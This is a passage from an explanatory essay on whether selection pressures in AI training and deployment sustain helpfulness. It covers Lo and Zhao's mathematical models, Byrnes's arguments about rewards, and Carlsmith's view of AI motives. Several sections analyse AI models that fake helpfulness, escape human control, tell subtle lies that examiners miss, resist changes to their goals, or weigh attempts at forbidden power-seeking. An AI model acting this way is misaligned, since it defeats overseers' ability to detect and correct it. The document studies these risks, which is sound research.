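Boudry and Friederich's argument relies on people controlling which AI systems get copied. Even without that control, people might have something that AI systems need. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to find out when that would be true. They conclude that selection favours AI that benefits people only while those systems can't easily do without people's help. Dependence alone isn't enough, because people must also direct their help to the systems that benefited them.

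### Why a lineage might divide its copies

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) illustrate the model with a simple case in *Alignment by Socialization*. In each generation, every copy in a lineage either completes its task or obeys a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20 per cent, and within a generation it rewards the same action for every copy. Copies that take the rewarded action multiply and the others leave no successors, so a lineage is insured against dying out only if some of its copies take each action.

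A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But if all copies do this, the lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct. A lineage that puts 80 per cent of its copies on the task and 20 per cent on the rule survives either way and grows fastest in the long run, although each copy succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If each successful copy leaves two successors, this lineage grows by about 21 per cent per generation on average, while one that divides its copies evenly doesn't grow.

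### How much helpfulness selection favours

In Lo and Zhao's model, the danger is a failure that hits every copy in a lineage at once, such as a fault in the shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. They count AI in instances, each of which is enough computing power to run one copy of a reference model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either uses some of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of them to replicate itself. Lo and Zhao assume that the second option harms people, so an instance that provides the service also gives up a gain it could have made at their expense.

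The result depends on these quantities:

- *p* is the chance of a shared failure in any one cycle.
- *c* is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping people.
- *s* is targeting accuracy. People support a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.
- *r* = 2*s* − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities. It is 1 if people never make a mistake and 0 if they choose at random.
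- *h*<sub>H</sub> is the number of successors that people's help gives an instance after a failure.
- *h*<sub>A</sub> is the number it has after a failure without any help.
- *m* is the number of successors that a self-directed instance has in a normal cycle without a reward.
- *B* is the reward people give in normal cycles, as a fraction of *m*.

The table shows how many successors an instance has on average.

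| | Cycle with a failure | Normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful** | *sh*<sub>H</sub> + *h*<sub>A</sub> | *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) |
| **Self-directed** | (1 − *s*)*h*<sub>H</sub> + *h*<sub>A</sub> | *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) |

Take the case without rewards in normal cycles (*B* = 0), and let a share *f* of a lineage's instances be helpful. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

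*p* log[(1 − *s*)*h*<sub>H</sub> + *h*<sub>A</sub> + *frh*<sub>H</sub>] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *cf*)].

A larger *f* increases the first term, because more instances recover after a failure, and reduces the second, because helping uses up resources in normal cycles. The total is highest where the two effects balance:

*prh*<sub>H</sub> / [(1 − *s*)*h*<sub>H</sub> + *h*<sub>A</sub> + *frh*<sub>H</sub>] = (1 − *p*)*c* / (1 − *cf*).

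Solving for *f* gives the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours:

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/*r*.

If the result is below 0 the favoured share is 0, and if it is above 1 the share is 1.

Lo and Zhao call the three parts hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge, *p*/*c*, is the value of helpfulness as insurance. It rises when failures are more common and falls when helping takes more resources. Leakage is the protection that self-directed instances get because people sometimes help them by mistake. Substitution is the protection a lineage can provide for itself.

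If people choose at random whom to help (*s* = ½), selection does not favour any helpfulness, because self-directed lineages share equally in any extra support that helpful AI makes possible. With *c* = 0.05, a helpful lineage shrinks by 5 per cent relative to a self-directed rival in each normal cycle. If the two start out the same size, the helpful lineage is about 8 per cent as large as its rival after 50 normal cycles.

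### A worked example

Suppose that a shared failure happens once in 50 cycles on average (*p* = 0.02), that helping uses up 5 per cent of an instance's resources (*c* = 0.05), and that people target their help correctly nine times in ten (*s* = 0.9, so *r* = 0.8). The hedge is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40 and leakage is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.12. If the lineage can't recover by itself, selection therefore favours helpfulness in about 28 per cent of its instances. The table shows the effect of changing one or two of these conditions.

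| Targeting accuracy *s* | AI's own repair capacity relative to people's, *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub> | Reward in normal cycles *B* | Favoured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | above 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| below 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | any | 0.0625 | 1 |

People who reward the right AIs three times out of four would get no helpfulness in return here. Greater accuracy can make up for some independence, but once the AI's own repair capacity reaches about 41 per cent of people's, even perfect targeting has no effect.

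A small reward in normal cycles has a much larger effect than rescue after rare failures. It changes the hedge to *p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*)/(*c* − *rB*), which grows quickly as *rB* approaches *c*. When *rB* is at least *c*, helping gains at least as much as it loses in normal cycles, so selection favours it in every instance. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with targeting accuracy in place of relatedness, because in both the benefit has to reach those who carry the helpful trait more often than those who don't. In the example, *B* = 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625 is enough however well the AI can repair itself. If it can't repair itself at all, about 0.04 is enough, because the hedge makes up the difference.

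### How AI could stop needing people

The AI's outside option is its own repair capacity, which selection can improve. With *h*<sub>H</sub> = 1, each unit of resources spent on helping people brings *r*/*c* = 16 units of repair after a failure. A lineage could instead spend those resources on its own backups and repair systems. Selection favours helping as long as these return less than 16 units of repair per unit spent. Once they return more, the share of resources that selection favours spending on help drops straight to zero.

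Dependence can also weaken without any new technology. Suppose that people can provide only a fixed total amount of repair. If AI's own capacity per instance is 5 per cent of what people now offer each one, the favoured share is 0.22. If the number of instances then grows fivefold, people can offer each one only a fifth as much, so the ratio rises to 25 per cent and the favoured share falls to zero. This applies to things like spare hardware and engineers' time, but much less to software patches, since one patch can repair every copy.

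AI needs more from people than repair. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) also lists data, energy, evaluation, legal permission and social legitimacy. Becoming more skilled doesn't automatically give an AI these things. A system that could fix its own damaged code would still need electricity and, as long as people can enforce their laws, permission to operate.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is more pessimistic. It uses bargaining theory, in which people's leverage comes from what AI needs from them and from the damage they could do to it if bargaining failed. It argues that people will not have enough leverage once AI is far more capable than they are. The relationship would then stay good for people only if misaligned variants of AI reliably faced sanctions. People could hardly impose those sanctions through their own bargaining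 power, so the sanctions would have to come from other AI systems or from safeguards that people had set up earlier.

### Why people may stop paying to reward good behaviour

Finding out which AI systems behaved well takes time and money. Lo and Zhao model two inherited types of people. Checkers spend resources to target their help, while others help AI systems at random. If helpful AI benefits everyone equally, checkers gain no more than the others but spend more, so selection gradually removes them. This is the same kind of problem as the second-order free-rider problem in punishment.

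In the worked example, suppose checkers are right nine times in ten and everyone else is right half the time. Average accuracy is then above 0.78 only if more than about 69 per cent of people check. Below that level, AI lineages gain nothing by being helpful, so the remaining checkers' effort is wasted.

Checking can survive if checkers keep enough of the benefit, but only once enough people are already doing it. A customer who compares AI services keeps much of the benefit of choosing well. Someone who investigates whether a service cheats third parties usually doesn't, so restraint toward outsiders is the behaviour people are most likely to stop rewarding. However, the model leaves out governments, which can fund checking through taxes, and assumes that people's habits change only through inheritance. Real people can learn within a few months that checking is worthwhile, or give it up just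 as quickly.

### When some helpfulness is too little

Selection favours the share of helpfulness that is best for the AI lineage, which may not be enough for people. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful activity raises the growth rate of the human population and self-directed activity lowers it. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to AI's influence, and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population survives in the long run only if the share of helpful activity exceeds

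harm per unit of self-directed activity / (harm per unit of self-directed activity + benefit per unit of helpful activity).

If self-directed activity does half as much harm as helpful activity does good, at least a third of AI activity must be helpful for people to survive. AI must be able to repair itself to outgrow people without their help, but this ability lowers the helpful share that selection favours. In the worked example, if AI's repair capacity is 10 per cent of people's, the favoured share is 16 per cent, and people would die out even though some AI activity still helped them. If self-directed activity does only a quarter as much harm as helpful activity does good, the required share falls to 20 per cent. AI's repair capacity must then stay below about 6 per cent of people's, a much stricter limit than the 23 per cent at which helpfulness disappears.

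In this model, if AI's influence has a limit, an AI population that can't repair itself at all never eliminates people, even if most of its activity is harmful. As people become fewer, they can repair less of the AI, so the next failure destroys more of it and people recover. This protects humanity as a whole, but a great many people could die before the recovery.

Chance can also affect the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, people's repair capacity grew with their numbers, which made helpfulness more valuable to the AI. People came out ahead in 52 per cent of the runs. In one of these, five early failures held AI back while the human population grew. A run in which people died out had only one early failure.

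Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of assumptions at random from ranges they considered illustrative. When AI depended entirely on people and people gave no rewards in normal cycles, selection favoured more than the required share of helpfulness in only 2.4 per cent of combinations. A reward of 20 per cent in normal cycles raised this to 36 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities of survival, because survival also depends on how fast AI grows, and nobody has data on how often such failures would happen. They do show that the argument from rescue alone is fragile and that regular rewards make it much stronger.

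### What imperfect penalties select for

People can also penalise AI systems they judge to be self-directed, for instance by giving them less computing power. In an example from Lo and Zhao, real helpfulness lowers a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the systems that don't fake or escape.

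Helpful systems do best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. With a 10 per cent penalty, self-directed systems keep 91 per cent of their growth and helpful ones keep 89 per cent. With a 90 per cent penalty, helpful systems keep only 82 per cent because evaluators penalise some of them by mistake, while fakers keep 85 per cent.

If evaluators made half as many mistakes, even the maximum penalty would favour real helpfulness over faking. The upper limit also depends on the assumption that faking always works. If evaluators sometimes caught fakers, a heavier penalty would hurt fakers too.

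The companion paper *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. When the evaluation measures the wrong thing, trying more variants makes the agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their scores improve.

Helpfulness produced by penalties will also fade after the penalties end, unless people's other rewards support it, but the decline can be slow. In simulations with 50 AI cycles per human generation, at least 87 per cent of AI activity was still helpful on average during the first human generation without penalties, even though selection was pushing that share toward a level between 20 and 48 per cent, depending on the conditions. Good behaviour soon after people give up control would therefore be weak evidence that it will last.

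### Learned conduct and fixed prohibitions

Brennan and colleagues examine how an AI agent might come to follow a rule of conduct and how later training affects it. They begin with agents that always complete the task. In a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is done, a lineage of these agents grows faster than any other, because every copy that obeys the rule instead of completing the task is lost. Outside the sandbox, if obeying the rule is rewarded in one generation out of five, the same lineage lasts five generations on average. Success in the sandbox therefore doesn't show that an agent will survive in an environment that also rewards conduct.

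A developer could instead give the agent fixed weights for the task and the rule, but a valuable enough task would then outweigh the rule. An assistant that should never share a certain document will almost certainly share it if the request is urgent enough, unless it gives urgency no weight. But ignoring urgency makes it worse at requests where people do want the task done.

An agent can also learn from experience which action people reward in each situation. In the simplest version, it counts each action's successes, starting from one imaginary success, and chooses an action with a probability equal to that action's share of all successes so far. After 100 encounters in which people rewarded it for following the rule, it breaks the rule with a probability of 1/102, or about 1 per cent.

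If developers then train this agent in a sandbox that rewards only the task, each encounter counts against the rule. After 100 such encounters, the agent is as likely to break the rule as to keep it. But someone who checks one decision per encounter will probably see a violation within the first 12. Ten times as much earlier experience with people raises these numbers to 1,000 and 37. If someone checks 100 running copies of the more experienced agent, at least one will probably break the rule within four encounters each.

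An agent that gives recent experience more weight is much easier to corrupt. If each encounter moves its behaviour a tenth of the way toward whatever earned the latest reward, seven sandbox encounters are enough to reverse its disposition, no matter how long people trained it beforehand.

Developers can avoid this erosion by building in a fixed prohibition, but the agent then can't learn that the prohibition was a mistake. Brennan and colleagues compare the two options over 139 encounters. If people never want the task done, the counting agent breaks the rule about 4.5 times on average, and a prohibition prevents this. If people want the task done in 5 per cent of encounters, and copies that refuse then leave no successors, a lineage with the prohibition lasts 20 encounters on average, while a group of 100 counting agents has a 92 per cent chance of lasting all 139. Brennan and colleagues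 therefore recommend prohibitions when developers are sure of the rule, and learning when they are not.

This comparison overstates how dangerous prohibitions would usually be, because a copy that wrongly refuses a task rarely loses all its successors. Brennan and colleagues show that if the copy keeps half of them, always obeying the prohibition is best for the lineage whenever people want the task done no more than half the time.

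They also trained small neural networks on 144 situations, in 60 of which people never rewarded the task. The networks first had 20,000 rounds of human rewards, then 3,000 rounds in a sandbox, or about 21 sandbox encounters per situation. Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward. Those whose training kept mixing in old examples broke the rule in about 12 per cent of cases at the end, close to the counting agent's 13 per cent. Those trained only on the newest example broke it in more than 97 per cent of cases after three or four sandbox encounters per situation.

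Other networks used reinforcement learning to repeat whatever had earned them rewards. With old examples mixed in, they kept the rule almost perfectly throughout the sandbox phase. But when the researchers tested reinforcement-learning networks straight after the human phase, on tasks worth twice as much as any they had trained on, even those with old examples broke the rule 69 per cent of the time, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for the prediction networks. A network that kept the rule under familiar conditions did not necessarily keep it when there was more to gain. These networks had only two layers of 32 units each. Brennan and colleagues propose an equivalent experiment for language models, but nobody has yet run it.

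### How far the assumptions hold

The hedge works only if instances of the same lineage can behave differently. Copies of one model share their weights, so they may well all do the same thing in the same situation. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which they always behave identically, and find that selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the worked example, with AI entirely dependent on people, the favoured share falls from 28 per cent to zero. Targeting accuracy would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.93 for the favoured share to reach 100 per cent.

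The copies must also face the risk together. If each customer judges their own copy separately, a lineage with many customers never loses all its copies at once, so it doesn't need insurance. In the 80/20 example, the best policy for the lineage is then to choose the task every time. Many small, independent judgements could therefore select for breaking the rule, whereas one common standard would have preserved some obedience.

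Treating instances as reproducing individuals is questionable too. Unlike bacteria, a unit of computing power has no offspring. A company decides how many copies of a model to run, and the income from one copy may pay for a different model. If the shared weights had a fault, engineers would normally repair the model once and restart every copy, whether or not it had been helpful. The evolutionary model fits better if people choose between whole lineages, but then a lineage can't protect itself by having a mixture of helpful and unhelpful copies. This objection applies less to the condition *rB* ≥ *c*, because it doesn't depend on such a mixture.

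The human side of the model is even simpler. Two constants represent everything AI does to people, from curing diseases to taking their jobs, and the only outcome is the size of the population. But people in many countries have become healthier and richer while having fewer children. By this measure, an AI could count as harmful even if it improved everyone's life, and making people miserable would count as harmless if it didn't reduce their numbers.

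The model also treats "people" as a single party that both benefits from AI and decides which systems to restore. In practice, a failed system's owner usually makes that decision. Even owners who target accurately could therefore favour agents that are docile toward their customers and unrestrained toward everyone else.

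## The view that restraint must be learned from people or built into the reward

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI stays helpful only while people's rewards support it. People often behave well without such support. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the baseline experiments, 55 to 70 per cent of participants obeyed an arbitrary rule, although obeying left them worse off, they acted anonymously and alone, and breaking the rule hurt nobody.

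The result suggests that many people comply with a rule even when no partner, reputation or punisher gives them an incentive to. Obeying a pointless rule isn't restraint, though, since breaking it would have harmed nobody else. Steven Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that could explain such compliance. He argues that AI will lack this tendency unless it copies the mechanism's effects from people or someone builds the mechanism in.

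### A reward for being approved of

Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function. Pain counts against an action, eating when hungry counts in favour, and there are dozens of other innate drives. Byrnes explains Approval Reward with an imaginary acquaintance called Zoe. When Zoe and another person are paying attention to each other, her pleasure feels good to that person and her displeasure feels bad. The brain then generalises this response to times when Zoe is absent and the person only imagines what she would think.

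On this account, someone who returns a lost wallet unseen gets a reward at once, because imagining a friend's approval is pleasant. Byrnes thinks people probably get this kind of reward thousands of times a day. He explains saving up for a car in the same way. The car is three months off, but the saver can feel proud of the plan today.

Approval Reward could also weaken an AI's resistance to changes in its goals, which is one form of self-protection. Bostrom expected this resistance because an agent that wants a certain outcome normally has reason to go on wanting it. Byrnes thinks people mostly want to have the desires that their friends and heroes would admire, so if those friends admire someone who can change their mind, people feel fine about changing theirs.

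This argument depends on a brain circuit that is still hypothetical. The rule-following experiments fit Byrnes's account, but also fit a simple respect for rules that has nothing to do with approval.

### Why penalties for lying may teach concealment

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. A video-game score is behaviorist, and so is training on human preferences, because it scores only what the model writes. Approval Reward is different because it responds to what a person is thinking, including thoughts about how an act would look to a friend. AI researchers rarely use rewards that depend on the agent's internal state, though curiosity bonuses are an exception.

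The distinction matters because a behaviourist penalty for lying applies only when someone notices the lie. Suppose an agent gains 2 points for each lie and loses 10 if examiners notice it, which they do for 95 per cent of crude lies and 5 per cent of subtle ones. A crude lie then averages 2 − 9.5 = −7.5 points, and a subtle one 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. An agent that can't distinguish the two kinds and tells both equally often loses an average of 3 points per lie, so it learns to stop lying. An agent that can distinguish them learns to stop telling crude lies but keep telling subtle ones.

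Byrnes argues that training may not favour "never lie" over "never lie unless nobody will notice" just because the first rule is simpler, since game-playing AI can already learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. He also doubts that catching agents in staged temptations would change what they want, just as a prisoner whom guards have caught escaping several times will still leave if the guards are gone and the door is open.

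However, the prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him, and an AI need not start with a similar desire. Byrnes argues that an agent can learn to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them, and so will also discover that some violations go unpunished. This argument is more convincing for an agent that starts with random behaviour than for a language model, which may already follow a rule before reinforcement learning begins.

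A reward that responded to the agent's thoughts could penalise subtle lies too. If it detected 60 per cent of intentions to deceive, however subtle the lie, a subtle lie would average 2 − 6 = −4 points. But the agent might then learn to plan in ways that the reward didn't detect, and the same problem would recur in its reasoning. Byrnes acknowledges that he has not explained in detail how his pessimistic argument breaks down for such rewards.

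### Three kinds of AI

Byrnes thinks that whether future AI has anything like Approval Reward depends on how developers build it.

Language models learn from text by people who care what others think, and to some extent the models behave as if they cared too. Optimists take this as a reason for hope, while pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes says he doesn't know who is right, and he doesn't expect language models to develop into AI with fully general human abilities anyway.

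Agents that get their abilities from reinforcement learning instead of imitation will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do this. Even a close copy might have different effects in an AI, which doesn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Companies might also leave it out if it made their systems less competitive.

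In decision theory, an idealised utility maximiser chooses whatever action has the best expected outcome by a fixed standard. Byrnes sees no way, under common assumptions, to fit Approval Reward into this framework and keep the effects it has in people. Omohundro's chess robot is an idealised utility maximiser. It has no reason to be proud or ashamed of wanting to win, because its desires matter to it only insofar as they affect how many games it wins.

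### How much restraint imitation can supply

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Byrnes argues that in practice an AI can achieve impressive things in only two ways. It can search for actions that achieve its goal, and will then use any means available unless its designers have found a way to prevent this. Or it can imitate skilled people, which doesn't make it ruthless by default because the people it imitates mostly aren't.

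Many researchers who worry about AI are more hopeful than Byrnes. He describes a larger group who put the chance of human extinction from AI between 5 and 50 per cent and don't expect AI to be ruthless unless competition, carelessness or malice makes it so.

Byrnes expects language models to shift from imitating people to pursuing results. He imagines millions of them sealed inside a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks how they could build new sciences as people did. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only a process that selects for results could keep working for that long. As the models learned more from their own discoveries, human text would influence them less. He sees a milder form of this in existing training. Models that have had reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers have often lied and cheated, and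 he expects more such training to dilute what they learned from people.

The amount of dilution depends on what else developers do. Suppose each round of reinforcement learning removes 1 per cent of the restraint a model still has from human text. After 100 rounds, 37 per cent of the original restraint is left, and after 500, less than 1 per cent. If developers also restore 2 per cent of the missing restraint after every round, the level settles at about 67 per cent. Byrnes doubts that they could keep restoring it, because training a model to keep a promise to be honest works only while the model still connects promises with conduct as human writers do.

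Another objection, from one of his readers, was that people also judge ideas by results, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless about it, so a model that imitated human discovery well enough might copy that restraint too. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new subject, but not the learning in between. Even if that's true, it doesn't show that a model that did learn to make discoveries as people do would lose its restraint.

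### Kindness as an accident of ancestry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that human kindness was a matter of luck. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that it began with our ancestors' need to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Because other people's brains resembled their own, they could use their own to work out what someone else was likely to think. On this account, imagining other people's thoughts was not fully separate from their own feelings, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe.

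Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI no such shortcut, because an AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain and has to learn about people from scratch. Even aliens that evolved by natural selection might not be kind in general. They might have been good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, and so have evolved to help each individual in proportion to how closely they were related. Soares has also argued that caring about others is only one way to win allies. A record of honesty might also win them, as might a mind that others can easily read.

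Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that accidents of culture also widened people's moral concern. They note that the belief that God made everyone helped to end slavery, and they doubt that every path history could have taken would have led people to universal moral concern.

Their account of empathy applies less neatly to language models than to AI in general. People predict what others will do by using a brain that already runs their own lives. A language model learns to predict people first, and developers then use that ability to produce the model's own conduct. In both cases, the same machinery produces one's own behavior and predicts that of others. The model may still lack anything like a wince at another's pain, since it could predict what a kind person would write without having any concern of its own.

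### Safe motives that need not be human

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks AI trained by current methods may well have strange motives, but he is less sure that these would be disastrous. He discusses the book in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, written when he was about to join the AI company Anthropic. He grants that an AI with even slightly wrong values would be dangerous if it pursued a long-term outcome as hard as it could. He would rather build AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power or resist shutdown.

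Such an AI needs motives that concern its own actions rather than their long-term results. An agent that rejects lying in this way will refuse to lie now, even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. Its motives needn't resemble a human conscience, as long as they work in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would but can still be reliable enough to use.

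Carlsmith also thinks that training on human text makes the concepts of honesty and harmlessness more likely to shape a language model's motives, because the model learns them early in training. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't make our ancestors want genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. He adds that anyone who treats a model's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence should treat its good behaviour there as evidence too.

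On his account, whether an AI attempts something forbidden depends on how much it wants the power it would gain, how averse it is to the act itself and how much it fears failure. Suppose the power is worth 10 units to an AI, its aversion to the act counts for 6, and one attempt in five fails, gaining no power and losing 30 units. An attempt is then worth 8 − 6 − 6 = −4 units on average, so the AI holds back. If it became so capable that it couldn't fail, an attempt would be worth 10 − 6 = 4 units, and only an aversion greater than 10 would stop it.

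An AI that is averse to lying might also find a way to gain the same power without lying. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously. He argues that relying on strange motives to restrain AI that is smarter than people might work, but he considers it extremely dangerous.

### Whether restraint needs the human mechanism

Even if human restraint depends on a special mechanism, it doesn't follow that AI will lack restraint, because something else might produce it. Bshary and Grutter's cleaner fish learned, without social approval, to pass up food they preferred when eating it made the plate disappear.

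Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI needn't work the way people do inside, just as a robot arm works without the blood and soft skin that a human arm needs. But the robot arm can still lift things, because engineers designed it to and checked that it could. Developers might likewise produce restraint by an unfamiliar route if they selected for it and could tell whether they had succeeded. That would be much harder to check than lifting, because subtle lies are difficult to detect.

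The inference is stronger for restraint that continues even when nobody can respond if it stops. The fish had a reason to hold back only while the plate could be taken away. To keep holding back without such a reason, an AI would need something that serves the same function as Approval Reward, such as habits copied from people or an aversion to certain acts. Byrnes gives good reasons to think that rewards for outcomes alone won't reliably produce this, but those reasons don't rule out the other ways an AI could acquire it.

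### What partner choice adds

Partner choice and Approval Reward are compatible explanations of human restraint. Partner choice, reputation and punishment may explain why ancestors who cared about approval left more descendants, while Approval Reward is a proposal about what those descendants inherited. If both are right, people can show restraint today even when no partner will notice, because the selection pressure acted on their ancestors.

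According to Byrnes, selection would produce a desire for approval, instead of the ability to work out when approval is useful, because people are not very good planners. People who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, even though they know that injuries will harm them later. People who didn't care what others thought might neglect their reputations in the same way. A much better planner could do at least as well by seeking approval only when it was useful. So if developers put very capable AI agents under the pressures that human ancestors faced, they might get calculating agents instead of conscientious ones. By Frank's argument about conscience, however, calculation may be a disadvantage if partners can recognise and avoid calculating agents.

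A language model can pick up considerate habits from human text even if no partner ever rejected a ruthless version of it. Partner choice then matters mainly for whether the model keeps those habits. They may last if developers, customers and other agents keep choosing considerate models, but later training could remove them if people and agents choose whichever model finishes the most work.

Such a model may also copy the less attractive effects of Approval Reward. Byrnes thinks it makes people seek credit, avoid blame and pursue status, and that they care most about the opinions of friends and people they admire. Approval Reward would likely have this bias if partner choice shaped it, because a possible partner's good opinion was worth more than that of someone with nothing to offer. An AI that learned restraint from people might therefore also learn to flatter those whose approval matters,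 and be least restrained toward people whom human writers seldom tried to please.

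## What in AI training and deployment resembles partner choice

Whether a language model keeps the considerate habits it picked up from human text depends on its later training and deployment. Hendrycks describes the pressures at these stages as a form of natural selection, as do Lo and Zhao. Drexler and Boudry object that training adjusts a model rather than eliminating it. But developers also discard whole versions of a model, and customers can stop using a product. The table shows how the stages differ.

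| Stage | Who or what chooses | What they can see | What the rejected variant loses | Whose interests enter the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A formula that compares predictions with real text | The words that came next | Nothing; the weights shift slightly | Nobody's |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | An automatic checker | Usually only the result | That way of acting becomes rarer | Other people's only if the check covers them |
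| Training on preferences | Human raters or an AI judge | Two or more answers | That kind of answer becomes rarer | The raters', and other people's if raters notice and care |
| Training with several agents | The reward rule, and other agents if they can refuse or leave | Whatever the environment shows them | Reward, so that behaviour becomes rarer | Those of agents whose payoffs the reward includes |
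| Choice among versions | Developers | Test results and trial use | Its release, and often its role as the basis for later versions | Those the developers test for |
| Choice by customers | Customers | Results, price and reputation | Income and running copies | Mainly the customers' own |

### Text and automatic checkers

Pretraining involves no partner who accepts or refuses the model. If people return a lost wallet in 80 per cent of otherwise similar stories, the model scores best by giving that ending a probability of 80 per cent, and scores worse if it always predicts a return. Pretraining can still pass on some effects of partner choice, which may have shaped the people who wrote the stories.

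In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program judges the model's attempts. Suppose a coding agent shares a computer with other users, who have no way to refuse it. It passes its tests in 60 per cent of attempts if it leaves their jobs alone, and in 70 per cent if it shuts those jobs down to free memory. If each pass earns one point, training favours shutting them down. Developers can reverse this by deducting more than 0.1 points from each attempt in which the agent does so, but they have to foresee the harm and write a check that detects it.

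Training can reinforce only what a model tries. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training favours, suggests that many current models don't learn certain kinds of cheating during reinforcement learning, even though these would have scored well, because they never try them. Restraint learned from text could survive for the same reason. If an agent never shuts down another user's job, training can't reinforce doing so, even if it would raise the agent's score.

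### One preference comparison in numbers

Preference training looks more like partner choice, because someone compares candidates and picks one. Suppose a user wants a refund for a jacket he has already worn. Answer A is a letter claiming that the jacket arrived torn, and answer B is an honest request. The reward model, which is the network that learns to predict raters' choices, currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The usual way to turn scores into a prediction is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out:

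P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)).

Here *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. With A at 2 and B at 1, the reward model predicts a 27 per cent chance that the rater will pick B. Suppose the rater does pick B. Training then raises B's score and lowers A's, both in proportion to how unexpected the choice was (1 − 0.27 = 0.73). If one step moves each score by 0.73, B's score becomes 1.73 and A's becomes 1.27, and the predicted chance of B rises to 61 per cent.

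Suppose the language model, which hasn't changed yet, writes letters like A 80 per cent of the time and letters like B 20 per cent. Reinforcement learning raises its expected score, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model. If these are the only two answers, the expected score minus the penalty is highest when the odds of B are multiplied by exp((*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>)/β). With β = 0.2, the odds of B rise from 0.25 to about 2.5, so the model writes B, the honest letter, 71 per cent of the time.

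When training compares two responses, each is judged against the other, as with Noë and Hammerstein's two birds. Only the difference between their scores matters, so adding 5 points to both changes nothing. If both responses are letters that cheat a shop, the better-written one wins, and the model can't learn from the comparison to stop cheating.

But the rejected bird lost her chance to breed. Both letters came from one model, which training keeps and makes more likely to write like the winner. This is closer to how Bshary and Grutter's cleaner fish learned when their plates disappeared. Unlike a reef client, though, a rater can't leave. According to the textbook, this kind of training usually treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. A rater who dislikes an answer therefore can't avoid the model later or warn other raters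 about it.

The shop, which would pay for the false claim, doesn't rate the letters. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer the false letter because it is more likely to work, and 30 per cent object to it. The reward model then learns to score the false letter ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than the other letter. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons doesn't produce a neutral "human preference" and can act as a hidden rule for weighing people's interests against each other. Developers could tell an AI judge to consider the shop's interests, but the judge might overlook the same harms as the model it is judging.

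### Several agents in training

When developers train several agents together, partner choice can literally happen if the agents can refuse or leave one another. How the developers assign rewards also affects what the agents learn, even if they are all copies of one network.

In the grabbing version of the donation game, a player can take 1 unit by making the other lose 3. When a network plays against a copy of itself and training scores each copy on its own payoff, grabbing adds 1 whatever the other copy does, so the network learns to grab. It learns to hold back if each copy is scored on the pair's total, because every grab lowers that total by 2. In both cases, the network learns nothing from the reward about people outside the game.

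### Adjusting a model and replacing it

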